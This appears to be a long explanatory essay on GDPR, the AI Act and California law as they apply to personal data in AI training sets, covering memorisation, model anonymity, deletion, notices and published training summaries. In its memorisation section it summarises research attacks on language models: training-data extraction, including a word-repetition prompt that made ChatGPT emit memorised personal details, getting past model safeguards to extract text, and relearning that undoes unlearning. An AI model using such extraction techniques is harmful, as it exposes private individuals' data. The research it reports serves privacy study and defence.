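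The Court answered that the data becomes personal again once it reaches someone who can identify the people in it. This solves the problem in principle, but somebody has to notice when the data reaches such a person. A developer that considers its data anonymous will not answer requests or report a leak, and the people in the data cannot check its assessment. The developer also has a financial interest in the result.

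The relative reading works best for coarse tables that stay with a few known recipients, and is much riskier for long records and free text. AI agents have identified the writers of pseudonymous posts for a few dollars each, so few developers can still plausibly claim to lack the means to identify people.

### What models memorise

A language model learns to predict the next token of its training text. It can predict common phrases from general patterns, but not the digits of a phone number, so it can lower its error on those digits only by adjusting its parameters to that particular number. If the model is likely to output the number after training, it has memorised it. Extraction means getting a model to output memorised text, usually by giving it the words that preceded that text in the training data, or by generating a lot of text and searching it for personal details.

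Short items are easier to extract than long ones. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it will complete a six-token phone number correctly 53% of the time (0.9⁶), but a 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

Recent measurements vary enormously:

| Test | Share reproduced |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, passages from the first Harry Potter novel (2025) | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, passages from *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel (2025) | 0.13% |
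| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, near-exact text of the first Harry Potter novel (2026) | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1, the same (2026) | 4.0% |
| A model with 6.9 billion parameters, e-mail addresses from its training data (2026) | About 20% |
| VaultGemma, 50-token passages from its training data (2025) | 0% |

The figures for Llama come from A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, who counted a passage if the model had at least a 50% chance of continuing it exactly for 50 tokens. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested the commercial models by giving them the start of the book and repeatedly asking them to continue. They had to get round the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 first. The rates are not comparable, and results for a bestseller quoted on thousands of websites are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a private person's CV.

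Duplicates explain much of the difference between the two novels. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated passages that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages that occurred once. In 2025 Johnny Wei and colleagues inserted invented biographies and other texts into training data at chosen frequencies. They found that the risk of memorisation depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the dataset, and that models can forget a text that does not recur later in training. Removing duplicates therefore protects privacy, though not completely. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 a person's contact details that had appeared in only one training document.

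A model can also memorise only a limited amount of data. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, it can store about 3.6 gigabytes, so it cannot have memorised most of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, which takes up roughly 60,000 gigabytes. But 3.6 gigabytes would still be enough for a 100-character entry on each of 36 million people.

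### Whether a model is personal data

The data protection authority of Hamburg argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Before training, software splits text into tokens. "Marta Lindqvist" might become five or six fragments, none of which identifies anybody.
2. Training turns the relationships between tokens into numbers. The model contains no entry for Lindqvist, and no code that stands for her.
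3. The model generates each answer anew from probabilities, so a correct statement about her does not prove that it was stored.
4. Attacks that extract training text may take disproportionate effort or be illegal, so they are not means that people are reasonably likely to use.

Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that storing a model is not a use of personal data, although training it and generating answers about people can be. On this view, a company may lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law when training it.

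The EDPB disagreed in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must assess each case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, taking into account all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, that someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data or that the model discloses such data in response to ordinary questions. Developers must be able to document this, for example with the results of attacks they have tried. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

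The first two steps of Hamburg's argument would also make a compressed file anonymous, since it contains no readable names, yet the file holds personal data for anyone who can open it. The dispute is therefore about what people can realistically get out of a model, and whether the result depends on the person's data having been in the training set.

Not every extraction rate helps show whether a model is anonymous in law. An attacker who can prompt a model with the words that precede an e-mail address in its training data probably already has the page containing the address. A 2023 test by Milad Nasr and colleagues is more telling. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually broke off and produced training text. For about $200 they obtained more than 10,000 memorised passages, and about 17% of the outputs they examined contained memorised personal details. OpenAI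 has since blocked this attack.

The 2026 tests avoid the problem because they used new, invented interviews with real people, so the three models that worked without a web search could not continue a memorised page. Chance does not explain a success rate of at least 15%, although a guess from general knowledge could occasionally be right.

This evidence refutes Hamburg's thesis as a general rule. It does not show that every model retains something about every person in its training data, and a model most likely retains nothing about someone named on a single web page. Training the model with and without a person's data and comparing its answers about that person would settle individual cases. This is practical for small models but not for the largest ones, so developers have to rely on attacks and on tests with inserted examples.

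The EDPB's 2026 draft makes the standard even stricter. Under the draft, a model fails the No Inference criterion if prompting it yields a specific and meaningful inference, and an attack counts as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. Nobody can separate the parameters that concern that person from the rest, so if a large model reveals one private individual's details, the rule for mixed datasets would seem to treat the whole model as containing personal data. VaultGemma has a better claim to anonymity than most models, though its guarantee covers individual passages of training text rather than everything about a person.

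Courts have begun to examine similar evidence in copyright cases. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of nine song lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce them. That month the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it did not store them. These rulings do not decide what counts as personal data.

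### What this means for deletion requests

Article 17 GDPR lets people have their personal data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful use or a successful objection. Whether the right helps them depends on the form their data has taken:

| What the controller holds | Effect of a request |
|---|---|
| Pseudonymised records and the key | It can find the person's records and must delete them if a ground applies |
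| Pseudonymised records without the key | If they are still personal data, it may refuse if it can show that it cannot tell which are the person's, unless the person supplies information that identifies them |
| Anonymous records | No right to deletion |
| A model that contains personal data | The right extends to the model, but deletion is technically difficult |
| An anonymous model | No right against the model, though people can still make requests about the training data and personal data in its answers |

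A person who wants their data left out has to ask before the controller anonymises it, because afterwards nobody can tell which row is theirs.

Lindqvist could demand under Hamburg's thesis that a chatbot stop giving out her phone number, but she would have no claim on the model itself. Under *Opinion 28/2024* she might have one, and an authority could, in serious cases, order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model. Retraining a large model for each request would be extremely expensive.

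Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" the information through further training. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether such methods remove facts or only hide them. Retraining models on some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned restored 88% of their original accuracy on the remaining facts. An attacker would need the model's parameters to do this, and anyone can get those if the developer has published them.

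Most developers will therefore use a filter that blocks certain answers. To run it, the developer has to keep a list of the names of people who asked to be forgotten. The filter can also block answers about other people with the same names. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off its answers whenever certain names came up, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convicted criminal. A filter for "Marta Lindqvist" would likewise block answers about everyone else with that name.

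False statements are harder to trace to anything in the model. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. The answer also gave his real home town and the correct number of children. These real details may have come from training data, but there was no record of a murder to delete. ChatGPT can now search the web, which helps it avoid the mistake, but the model's parameters might still produce it without the search.

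## Telling people that their data is used for training

People can object to training, or ask a developer to delete something about them, only if they know that the developer has their data. The GDPR therefore obliges controllers to inform them in three situations:

| | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The controller collects data from the person | The controller gets data elsewhere, for example by scraping or buying it | The person asks |
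| Deadline | At the time of collection | Within a reasonable period, one month at most | Within one month, or three if the request is complex |
| Specific content | Whether the person has to supply the data, and what happens if they don't | The kinds of data and where they came from | Whether the controller has data about the person, a copy of it, and what is known about its source |

Notices under Articles 13 and 14 must also give:

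- the controller's name and contact details, and those of its data protection officer if it has one
- the purpose and the legal ground, including the specific interest if the ground is legitimate interest
- the recipients of the data, or the kinds of recipient
- any transfer to countries outside the European Economic Area
- how long the controller will keep the data, or how it will decide this
- the person's rights, including the right to complain to an authority
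- any significant decisions that software makes about the person without human involvement

When Marta Lindqvist uploads her CV to a recruitment agency, the agency must give her an Article 13 notice on the upload page. It must give Dr Okafor, her referee, an Article 14 notice within a month, or sooner if it phones Okafor or passes on Okafor's number. If the agency decides two years later to train a ranking program on the CVs, it must tell both of them before it starts. If it plans from the outset to give coded CVs to a developer, it must disclose that too, because *SRB* requires controllers to disclose recipients even if they may be unable to identify anyone.

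It is not always clear whether data was collected from the person it describes, in which case Article 13 of the GDPR applies, or obtained elsewhere, in which case Article 14 does. The Court of Justice held in December 2025 (C-422/24) that ticket inspectors who film passengers with body cameras collect the data from the passengers, so Article 13 applies. One could argue that a scraper that copies a person's own website also collects data from that person. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping apply Article 14 instead. The difference matters because only Article 14 has an exception for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort.

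Article 15 also lets people ask who has received their data. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, January 2023), the Court held that they can demand the recipients' names, unless the controller cannot identify the recipients or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. A developer that sold a dataset to four companies would have to name all four. The makers of CommonPool, which anyone can download, could probably describe only the kinds of people who have it.

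### The exception for disproportionate effort

Under Article 14(5)(b), a controller does not have to inform people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The provision mentions archives, research and statistics in particular. The EDPB accepts that other controllers can also use it, but not routinely. A controller must compare the effort of informing people with the effect on them of not knowing, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards that protect it. The controller makes this comparison for the dataset as a whole, not for each item.

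A controller that relies on the exception must still protect people's interests, and always has to publish the information it would otherwise have sent them. For scraped data, the EDPB expects the public notice to include:

- the contents of an Article 14 notice, with an explanation of how people can use their rights
- a precise indication of the sources, and whether they are publicly accessible
- the characteristics of the crawler
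- if a complete list of sources would take disproportionate effort, as full a list as possible, the types of source left out, and the reasons

It also recommends publishing a searchable list of the addresses of the scraped pages, with the dates of collection. A developer that uses somebody else's dataset should link to the organisation that scraped it and explain how that organisation collected the data. The law firm Reed Smith does not expect the final guidelines before the end of 2026. The AI Act separately requires a published summary of training data.

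The EDPB gives one example on each side of the line. In the first, a developer collects posts from social media and discussion forums going back 20 years. In the second, a developer wants to teach an existing language model the jargon of a closed group and collects the group's discussions. The third column of the table describes a typical web corpus, which the EDPB does not discuss:

| | Old forum posts | Closed group | Typical web corpus |
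|---|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands or millions | 5,000 | Many millions |
| Age of data | Up to 20 years | Up to two years | From last month to decades ago |
| Direct identifiers | None | Full names, e-mail addresses, participant numbers | On some pages |
| Means of contact | None | E-mail | For some people |
| Individual notice | Not required | Required | Unclear |

The first developer also leaves out pages on which people are directly identifiable. Few makers of web corpora do this. FineWeb, for example, still contains names, and much of its text is recent. A developer that uses such a corpus can cite the number of people in it, but can't claim it has no way to contact any of them. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* advises companies to justify the exception case by case rather than use it by default.

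### Whether size should be an excuse

Under the exception, a developer that scrapes data about 5,000 people has to write to each of them, while one that scrapes data about 500 million can post a notice on its website instead. Almost none of those 500 million people will see the notice, because hardly anybody reads the privacy policy of a company they have never dealt with. Lindqvist would have to suspect that someone had copied her CV, guess which developers might have done so, and search each one's list. Okafor may not know that the CV is online.

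A Polish case suggests how much individual notice can matter. In 2019 Poland's data protection authority fined Bisnode, a company that had copied information on more than six million business owners from public registers. Bisnode had e-mailed the owners whose e-mail addresses it had and put a notice on its website for the rest, arguing that letters would cost too much. Of the about 90,000 people it informed individually, more than 12,000 (roughly 13%) objected, and few of them would have looked for a notice on the website. A Warsaw court later agreed that Bisnode should have informed the owners who were still in business. People may feel differently about AI training than about a business database.

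Developers can reply that writing to everyone would make the intrusion worse. They would have to work out who wrote each page, find a current address, and keep a list that connects names and addresses with what people wrote. That list would be more dangerous than the corpus, particularly for people who posted under a pseudonym.

Article 11 GDPR supports this reply. If a controller's purpose does not require it to identify people, it does not have to obtain or keep extra information to identify them merely to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it is unable to identify someone, that person cannot use the rights in Articles 15 to 20, such as access, correction and deletion, until they supply details that identify them. Lindqvist, for example, could send the address of the web page that contains her CV. These rights do not include the right to object (Article 21), but a developer would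 need the same details to find the data she objects to.

The reply is convincing for posts without names but weaker for a CV with an e-mail address on it. Developers already run software that finds and deletes such addresses. Before deleting an address, the software could send it a standard message with a link to the page. This would take little effort per person, and developers would not need to find out who anyone is.

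Contacting people this way would also go wrong fairly often. Many of the addresses no longer work, some belong to someone other than the person the page is about, and recipients would probably think the message was a scam. Since many corpora contain the same pages, one blogger might also get dozens of messages about a single post. A joint notice from several developers would avoid this, but nobody is required to organise one.

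A searchable list of web page addresses is probably the best substitute. It would tell Lindqvist whether a developer had scraped her site, without creating a search engine for people's names, but it would help Okafor much less. The number of people should count on both sides of the comparison, since a larger collection takes more effort to announce but also leaves more people uninformed. Once a developer has working e-mail addresses, e-mailing a million people doesn't take much more effort than e-mailing 5,000.

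### The Italian fine on OpenAI

Advertising is another way to reach people who don't suspect that their data was collected. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from using Italians' data in March 2023 and lifted the ban in April on several conditions. One was that OpenAI run a campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, to tell people that it had probably collected their data for training and that they could ask for the data to be deleted.

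OpenAI responded with a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, advertisements in two newspapers and a page on its website. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign with it beforehand, and doubted that OpenAI's further proposals would reach the intended public. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), announced that December, fined OpenAI €15 million for this and other violations and ordered a new six-month campaign.

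The decision also examined what OpenAI had told people by March 2023. The privacy policy was only in English and hard to find on the website, and people signing up could not read it before entering their details. It mentioned using content to improve and develop services, but the Garante found that this did not tell users about training, because nearly every online service claims to use data for improvement. A pop-up and two help articles gave more detail, but they could only supplement the policy.

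OpenAI pointed to the research papers, technical documents and blog posts it had published since 2019 as information for people who had never used ChatGPT. The Garante saw no reason why such people would have read them. It added that OpenAI could hardly claim ordinary people knew of its research while also describing ChatGPT's success as unexpected.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante had lost the power to make it. When a company has an establishment in an EU country, that country's data protection authority leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one on 15 February 2024, nine months before the fine.

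The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were over by then. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which any pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been taken. The court did not consider whether OpenAI's notices were adequate, as PPC Land (2026) points out. It had suspended the fine and the six-month campaign in March 2025, so the campaign never ran. The Garante has removed the decision from its website and says the removal is temporary. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante could still appeal at the time of the judgment.

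*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that the ruling may have left no authority able to punish OpenAI's conduct around the launch. The Irish authority's power comes from the Dublin subsidiary, which did not exist when ChatGPT was launched. The commentary questions whether Ireland can punish conduct from before the subsidiary existed, and favours a decision by the Court of Justice. One advantage of the court's rule is its clear cut-off date. The Garante's alternative depended on which violations were over, and its classification was debatable. It treated the failure to give notice as over on launch day, although OpenAI's policy still lacked the information four months later.

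The Garante can still act against companies without an EU establishment. In July 2026 it fined the US company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly for shortcomings in its privacy notice, as Borsa Italiana reported.

### Meta's notices, in Europe and Brazil

Meta could contact its users directly, so it could not justify relying on a public notice alone. Before it began training on public Facebook and Instagram posts on 27 May 2025, it informed European users in its apps or by e-mail. The Irish data protection authority, the DPC, had reviewed the plans and obtained several changes, including a longer notice period, a simpler objection form, and information on how to switch all published posts from public to private. Meta used people's public posts unless they objected, and Euronews (2025) reports that authorities in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg urged those who did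 not want their data used to object before the deadline.

The deadline for objecting mattered because Meta planned to use public posts from all earlier years. The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) explained in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that a later objection affects only future training, since past data is "irrevocably incorporated into artificial intelligence models". That wording is hard to reconcile with the authority's 2024 thesis that language models store no personal data.

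The Higher Regional Court of Cologne counted the notices in Meta's favour when it refused to stop the training. It noted that Meta had informed users in its apps and, where possible, by other means, and that users could object or make their posts private. The ruling is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), but it followed a preliminary review in urgent proceedings, so a court could decide differently after a full trial.

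Notices to users don't reach everyone who appears in users' posts. Someone without an account gets no message in the app. Users who object can control the use of their own posts, but Meta has acknowledged that it may still use information about them if they appear in another user's photo or caption, such as a birthday picture that a cousin has made public.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, had dealt with the same plan a year earlier. Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, gives people a right to clear information about the purpose, form and duration of any use of their data, who the controller is, and how it shares the data. Unlike the GDPR, it has no separate rules and deadlines for data not collected directly from them. In July 2024 the ANPD suspended Meta's training on Brazilian posts, partly because Meta had not informed people adequately. It lifted the suspension at the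 end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users by e-mail and in its apps and to offer a simpler objection form, open also to people without accounts. The outcome was much the same as in Europe, but the ANPD reached it by suspending the training first.

### OkCupid's photos

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to tell people that their data is used for training. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if a company deceives its customers, usually by breaking a promise. The dating app OkCupid had promised not to share users' personal information "except as indicated in this Privacy Policy" or after offering them an opt-out. The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave an unrelated company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, and placed no restrictions on their use. The company had asked for the photos because OkCupid's founders had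 invested in it.

Inside Privacy reports that the recipient was Clarifai, an AI company. Clarifai received the photos in 2014 and used them to build facial recognition software. OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group settled the case in March 2026. They paid no fine, but the settlement prohibits them from misrepresenting how they use personal data. According to HaystackID, the order lasts 20 years and includes ten years of reporting and record-keeping duties.

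Reuters reported in April that Clarifai had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. Users got this remedy 12 years late, but European authorities have so far hardly tried it. The FTC's case depended on what OkCupid had promised in its privacy policy. If the policy had allowed sharing with any company for any purpose, the case would have been much harder to make, even though users would have known no more about Clarifai.

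### What chatbot makers tell their users

A chatbot company collects conversations directly from its users, so in the EU it must give them the notice required by Article 13 of the GDPR and cannot use disproportionate effort as a reason not to. If the company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 also requires it to tell users about their right to object. It must present this right clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them.

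In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford assessed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mainly against Californian law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats. The policies often lacked essential information, so the researchers could only say what the companies appeared to do. They studied only the policies, which change often, and not the companies' systems. Parents are unlikely to be able to tell from a policy whether a company trains on children's chats if specialists can't.

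Companies can also ask users directly. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not previously trained on consumer chats by default, showed users a pop-up about a change in its terms. Users had to choose by 8 October whether to let the company train on their new and resumed chats. If they agreed, it would keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Users could learn far more from the pop-up than from a phrase about improving services. However, the switch in the pop-up was already set to allow training, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to it. Under the GDPR, a pre-set switch cannot count as consent, so a company that uses one needs another legal ground.

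Only the user sees the pop-up. If a recruiter pastes an applicant's CV into the chatbot and the company trains on that conversation, the company has obtained the applicant's data from someone else, so Article 14 applies. The CV probably contains the applicant's e-mail address, but the company would have to search its users' private conversations to find it.

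## Telling the public what a training dataset contains

Dataset documentation is for anyone, including developers deciding whether to use the data, journalists, authorities and people who suspect their data is in the dataset, whereas a GDPR notice is for the people whose data a controller holds. Marta Lindqvist can benefit from documentation without seeing it, if a researcher uses it to find a problem that affects her. But documentation describes the dataset as a whole, so a person can seldom learn from it whether their own data is included.

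### Datasheets

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each component, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for datasets. They wrote several dozen questions in seven groups, from why the makers created the dataset to how they will maintain it. The questions are meant to help makers reconsider their plans, so Gebru and colleagues want makers to read them before collecting any data and to answer them without using software to fill in the answers.

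To answer the questions about people, makers should state which subgroups the dataset identifies, how large each one is, and whether anyone could identify individuals from the data, alone or combined with other data. The question about sensitive data goes beyond Article 9 GDPR by also mentioning locations, financial data, criminal history and government identity numbers. Makers should also reproduce the exact wording of any notice and consent form, and explain how people can withdraw consent.

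Suppose that the recruitment agency wants to share 12,000 photographs of former applicants, one of each person, with developers of software that crops portraits. It could answer in either of these ways:

| Question | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgroups does the dataset identify, and how? | "The dataset is diverse." | "6,900 faces are labelled 'female' and 5,100 'male'. Three annotators judged each face. We did not ask the applicants." |
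| Can anyone identify the people? | "We removed all names." | "Yes. With a reverse image search, we found a named public profile for 31 of 200 randomly chosen people." |
| Is any of the data sensitive? | "We did not set out to collect sensitive data." | "Yes. 230 pictures show religious dress, and 85 show a wheelchair, a hearing aid or another sign of disability." |
| Did the people know and consent? | "All applicants accepted our privacy policy." | "In March 2026 we e-mailed 20,000 applicants the attached text. We included only the 12,000 who agreed." |
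| Can they withdraw? | "Applicants may contact us." | "Yes, with the attached form. We delete the picture within 30 days and ask recipients to do the same. Models already trained on it stay as they are." |

The vague answers could all be true, but the useful ones let a reader estimate the risk. For example, 31 matches in 200 suggest that a stranger could name roughly 1,300 to 2,500 of the 12,000 people. A serious weakness of a voluntary system is that giving these useful answers makes the agency look worse than a competitor who wrote "We removed all names".

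Gebru and colleagues do not intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains. CommonPool's creators stated in their datasheet that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". This admission, quoted in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, was candid and correct, but readers did not learn what kinds of sensitive data the dataset contained, or how much, until that paper's later audit.

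### The EU's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Providers of open models have the same duty. All providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission hopes the summaries will help data subjects use their rights, but the summaries don't replace the notices that the GDPR requires.

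These fields have the most to do with personal data:

| Source of the data | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name of each and a link to it. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or images |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description, which "could" mention personal data |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
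| Other private datasets, for example from data brokers | The names, if publicly known. Otherwise a general description, which "should" cover the nature of the content, for example personal data |
| The provider's own scraping | The crawler's name and behaviour, the period, the kinds of site, and a list of the top domains |
| Users | Whether the provider trained on their interactions with the model or on data from its other services, and which services those are |

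No field covers how much personal data the provider used, whether it included special categories, or how well any privacy filter worked. A provider that licensed CVs from a job board with the right to license them could tick "yes" and "text" without naming the board.

The domain list must contain the top 10% of scraped domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so a start-up that scraped five million sites has to name only 0.02% of them. A personal website with one CV on it will rarely appear on either list. The Commission recommends that providers tell people on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but the recommendation is voluntary and worded mainly for copyright holders.

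The list also leaves out everything a provider took from Common Crawl, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset. A provider that relies entirely on Common Crawl has to name it, but doesn't have to name any of the millions of websites in it.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It does not check whether a provider used a particular work. Providers must publish a summary for each new model by the day it goes on the EU market, and they have until August 2027 to do so for models released before August 2025.

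The large companies were slow to publish summaries of their training data. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing new models without any meaningful summary. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 that month, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. On the first day of enforcement, researchers in Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 missing, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. They have since found 80. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply.

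### California's AB 2013

California has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation of their training data since 1 January 2026. The law, AB 2013, covers systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. It has no size threshold, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that it may also apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the 12 required topics:

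- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the types of data and the number of data points, for which a range is enough
- whether the datasets contain copyrighted or similarly protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information, or aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers)
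- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- when it collected the data and first used it, and whether it is still collecting
- whether it used synthetic data

AB 2013's question about personal information is more direct than anything in the EU template, but it doesn't cover publicly available information, which the law's definition, taken from the California Consumer Privacy Act, excludes. A developer that had trained only on CVs that people had posted on their own public websites could probably answer "no".

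AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, though it is unclear how many violations one missing summary would count as.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California's law three days before it took effect. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more freely. As the law firm Jones Walker points out, he decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law is constitutional.

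The federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

| | Datasheet | EU public summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides it | Any dataset maker who chooses to | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of generative AI available in California |
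| What it covers | One dataset | All of a model's training data | All the datasets behind a system |
| Personal data | Identifiability, subgroups, sensitive data, notice, consent, withdrawal | Use of user data; personal data as an example of what to describe | Whether there is any, by California's definition |
| Penalty | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Probably through the Unfair Competition Law |

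Neither law would apply to the agency's photographs or to a program that only ranks CVs, because such a program is neither general-purpose nor generative. The makers of a dataset such as CommonPool have no duty under either law unless they release a model themselves.

### What developers have published

OpenAI published its seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with the model in September. OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, some of them of people. The summary has only one sentence about personal data, which appears twice: "We use advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information from training data." It doesn't say what the filters look for or how much they miss.

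For private datasets from third parties, OpenAI mentions "a diverse set of domains and contexts" and compliance with the law, but does not say whether the datasets contain personal data. The template requires the names of the top domains, but OpenAI names none and only describes kinds of site, such as legal resources, document-sharing services and "community and general-interest sites".

OpenAI's answers on user data are easy to misread. It ticks "no" for training on interactions with the model, presumably because nobody could have used GPT-6 Astra before its release, and "yes" for training on data from its other products, which it says include ChatGPT and Codex. Someone who stops reading at the "no" will wrongly conclude that OpenAI does not train on chats.

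OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five paragraphs. It states that "some of our data may include personal information" and mentions the opt-out for users. It dates the start of data collection to about 2018, whereas the EU summary dates OpenAI's crawled data from March 2013 onwards, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to pages archived by someone else, but the template has a separate field for such pages.

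In a notice on model training that also addresses people who have never used its products, Anthropic says it may process their data "incidentally". In an archived version, Anthropic adds that it trains Claude not to repeat personal data "incidentally captured in training data". Both companies acknowledge that their training data contains personal data, but neither estimates how much. The word "incidentally" describes the developer's intention, so the data could still include a very large number of CVs.

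In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) scored the five documents they could find in January on 242 points. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25%, though Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

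These scores measure how clearly and completely a provider filled in the form, and nobody checked the answers against the data. The image generator Bria scored 87% and 95% partly because it uses only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data.

In July, Maynard compared seven providers' summaries in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and found the column on user data the most informative. In that column, OpenAI and Meta answered "yes", while the makers of the open models Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 answered "no".

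The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers and others compile, scores large developers on 100 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, Alexander Wan and colleagues reported an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers had added indicators on how companies acquire data and use their customers' data, so a harder test may explain part of the fall. The edition was published before AB 2013 took effect and before the EU could impose fines, so it can't show whether either law has helped.

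### Trade secrets

xAI calls AB 2013 "really a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is plausible, since a competitor who learns that xAI has licensed a particular archive can approach the same owner. But xAI did not identify a specific secret that it would have to reveal, according to California's lawyers, and Bernal criticised its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", in words quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

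The European Commission tried to accommodate such concerns by requiring little detail about licensed data. As a result, people can't find out from the summary that a job board has licensed their CVs for training.

Much of what data subjects need to know would be of little use to a competitor. For example, a developer could report, without naming its sources, that 3% of a random sample of documents contained a private phone number and that its filter had found nine in ten of them. Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable objection to publishing long lists of sources, but it hardly justifies withholding figures like these. Neither law requires developers to publish such figures.

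### Compliance that informs nobody

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that listing a dataset's contents will not make companies accountable if their practices, standards and reasons stay hidden. OpenAI's sentence about filtering is a good example. The recall of the company's own Privacy Filter varied widely between tests, and readers of the summary can't tell how much personal information is left in GPT-6 Astra's training data.

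Maynard adds that no outsider audits the answers and that nobody keeps a central register of the summaries. The Dublin researchers found some of them only by accident. A company can therefore formally meet its duty with a summary that few people find and that contains little information.

But even a summary with little detail can help someone trace their data. OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source of text, and anyone can search Common Crawl's index by web address. Lindqvist could look up her website there to see whether the archive has a copy. She still wouldn't know whether OpenAI's filters had kept the page, but she would know whom to ask. The AI Office can also insist on the missing domain names, and the Commission can revise the template.

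### Letting people search a dataset

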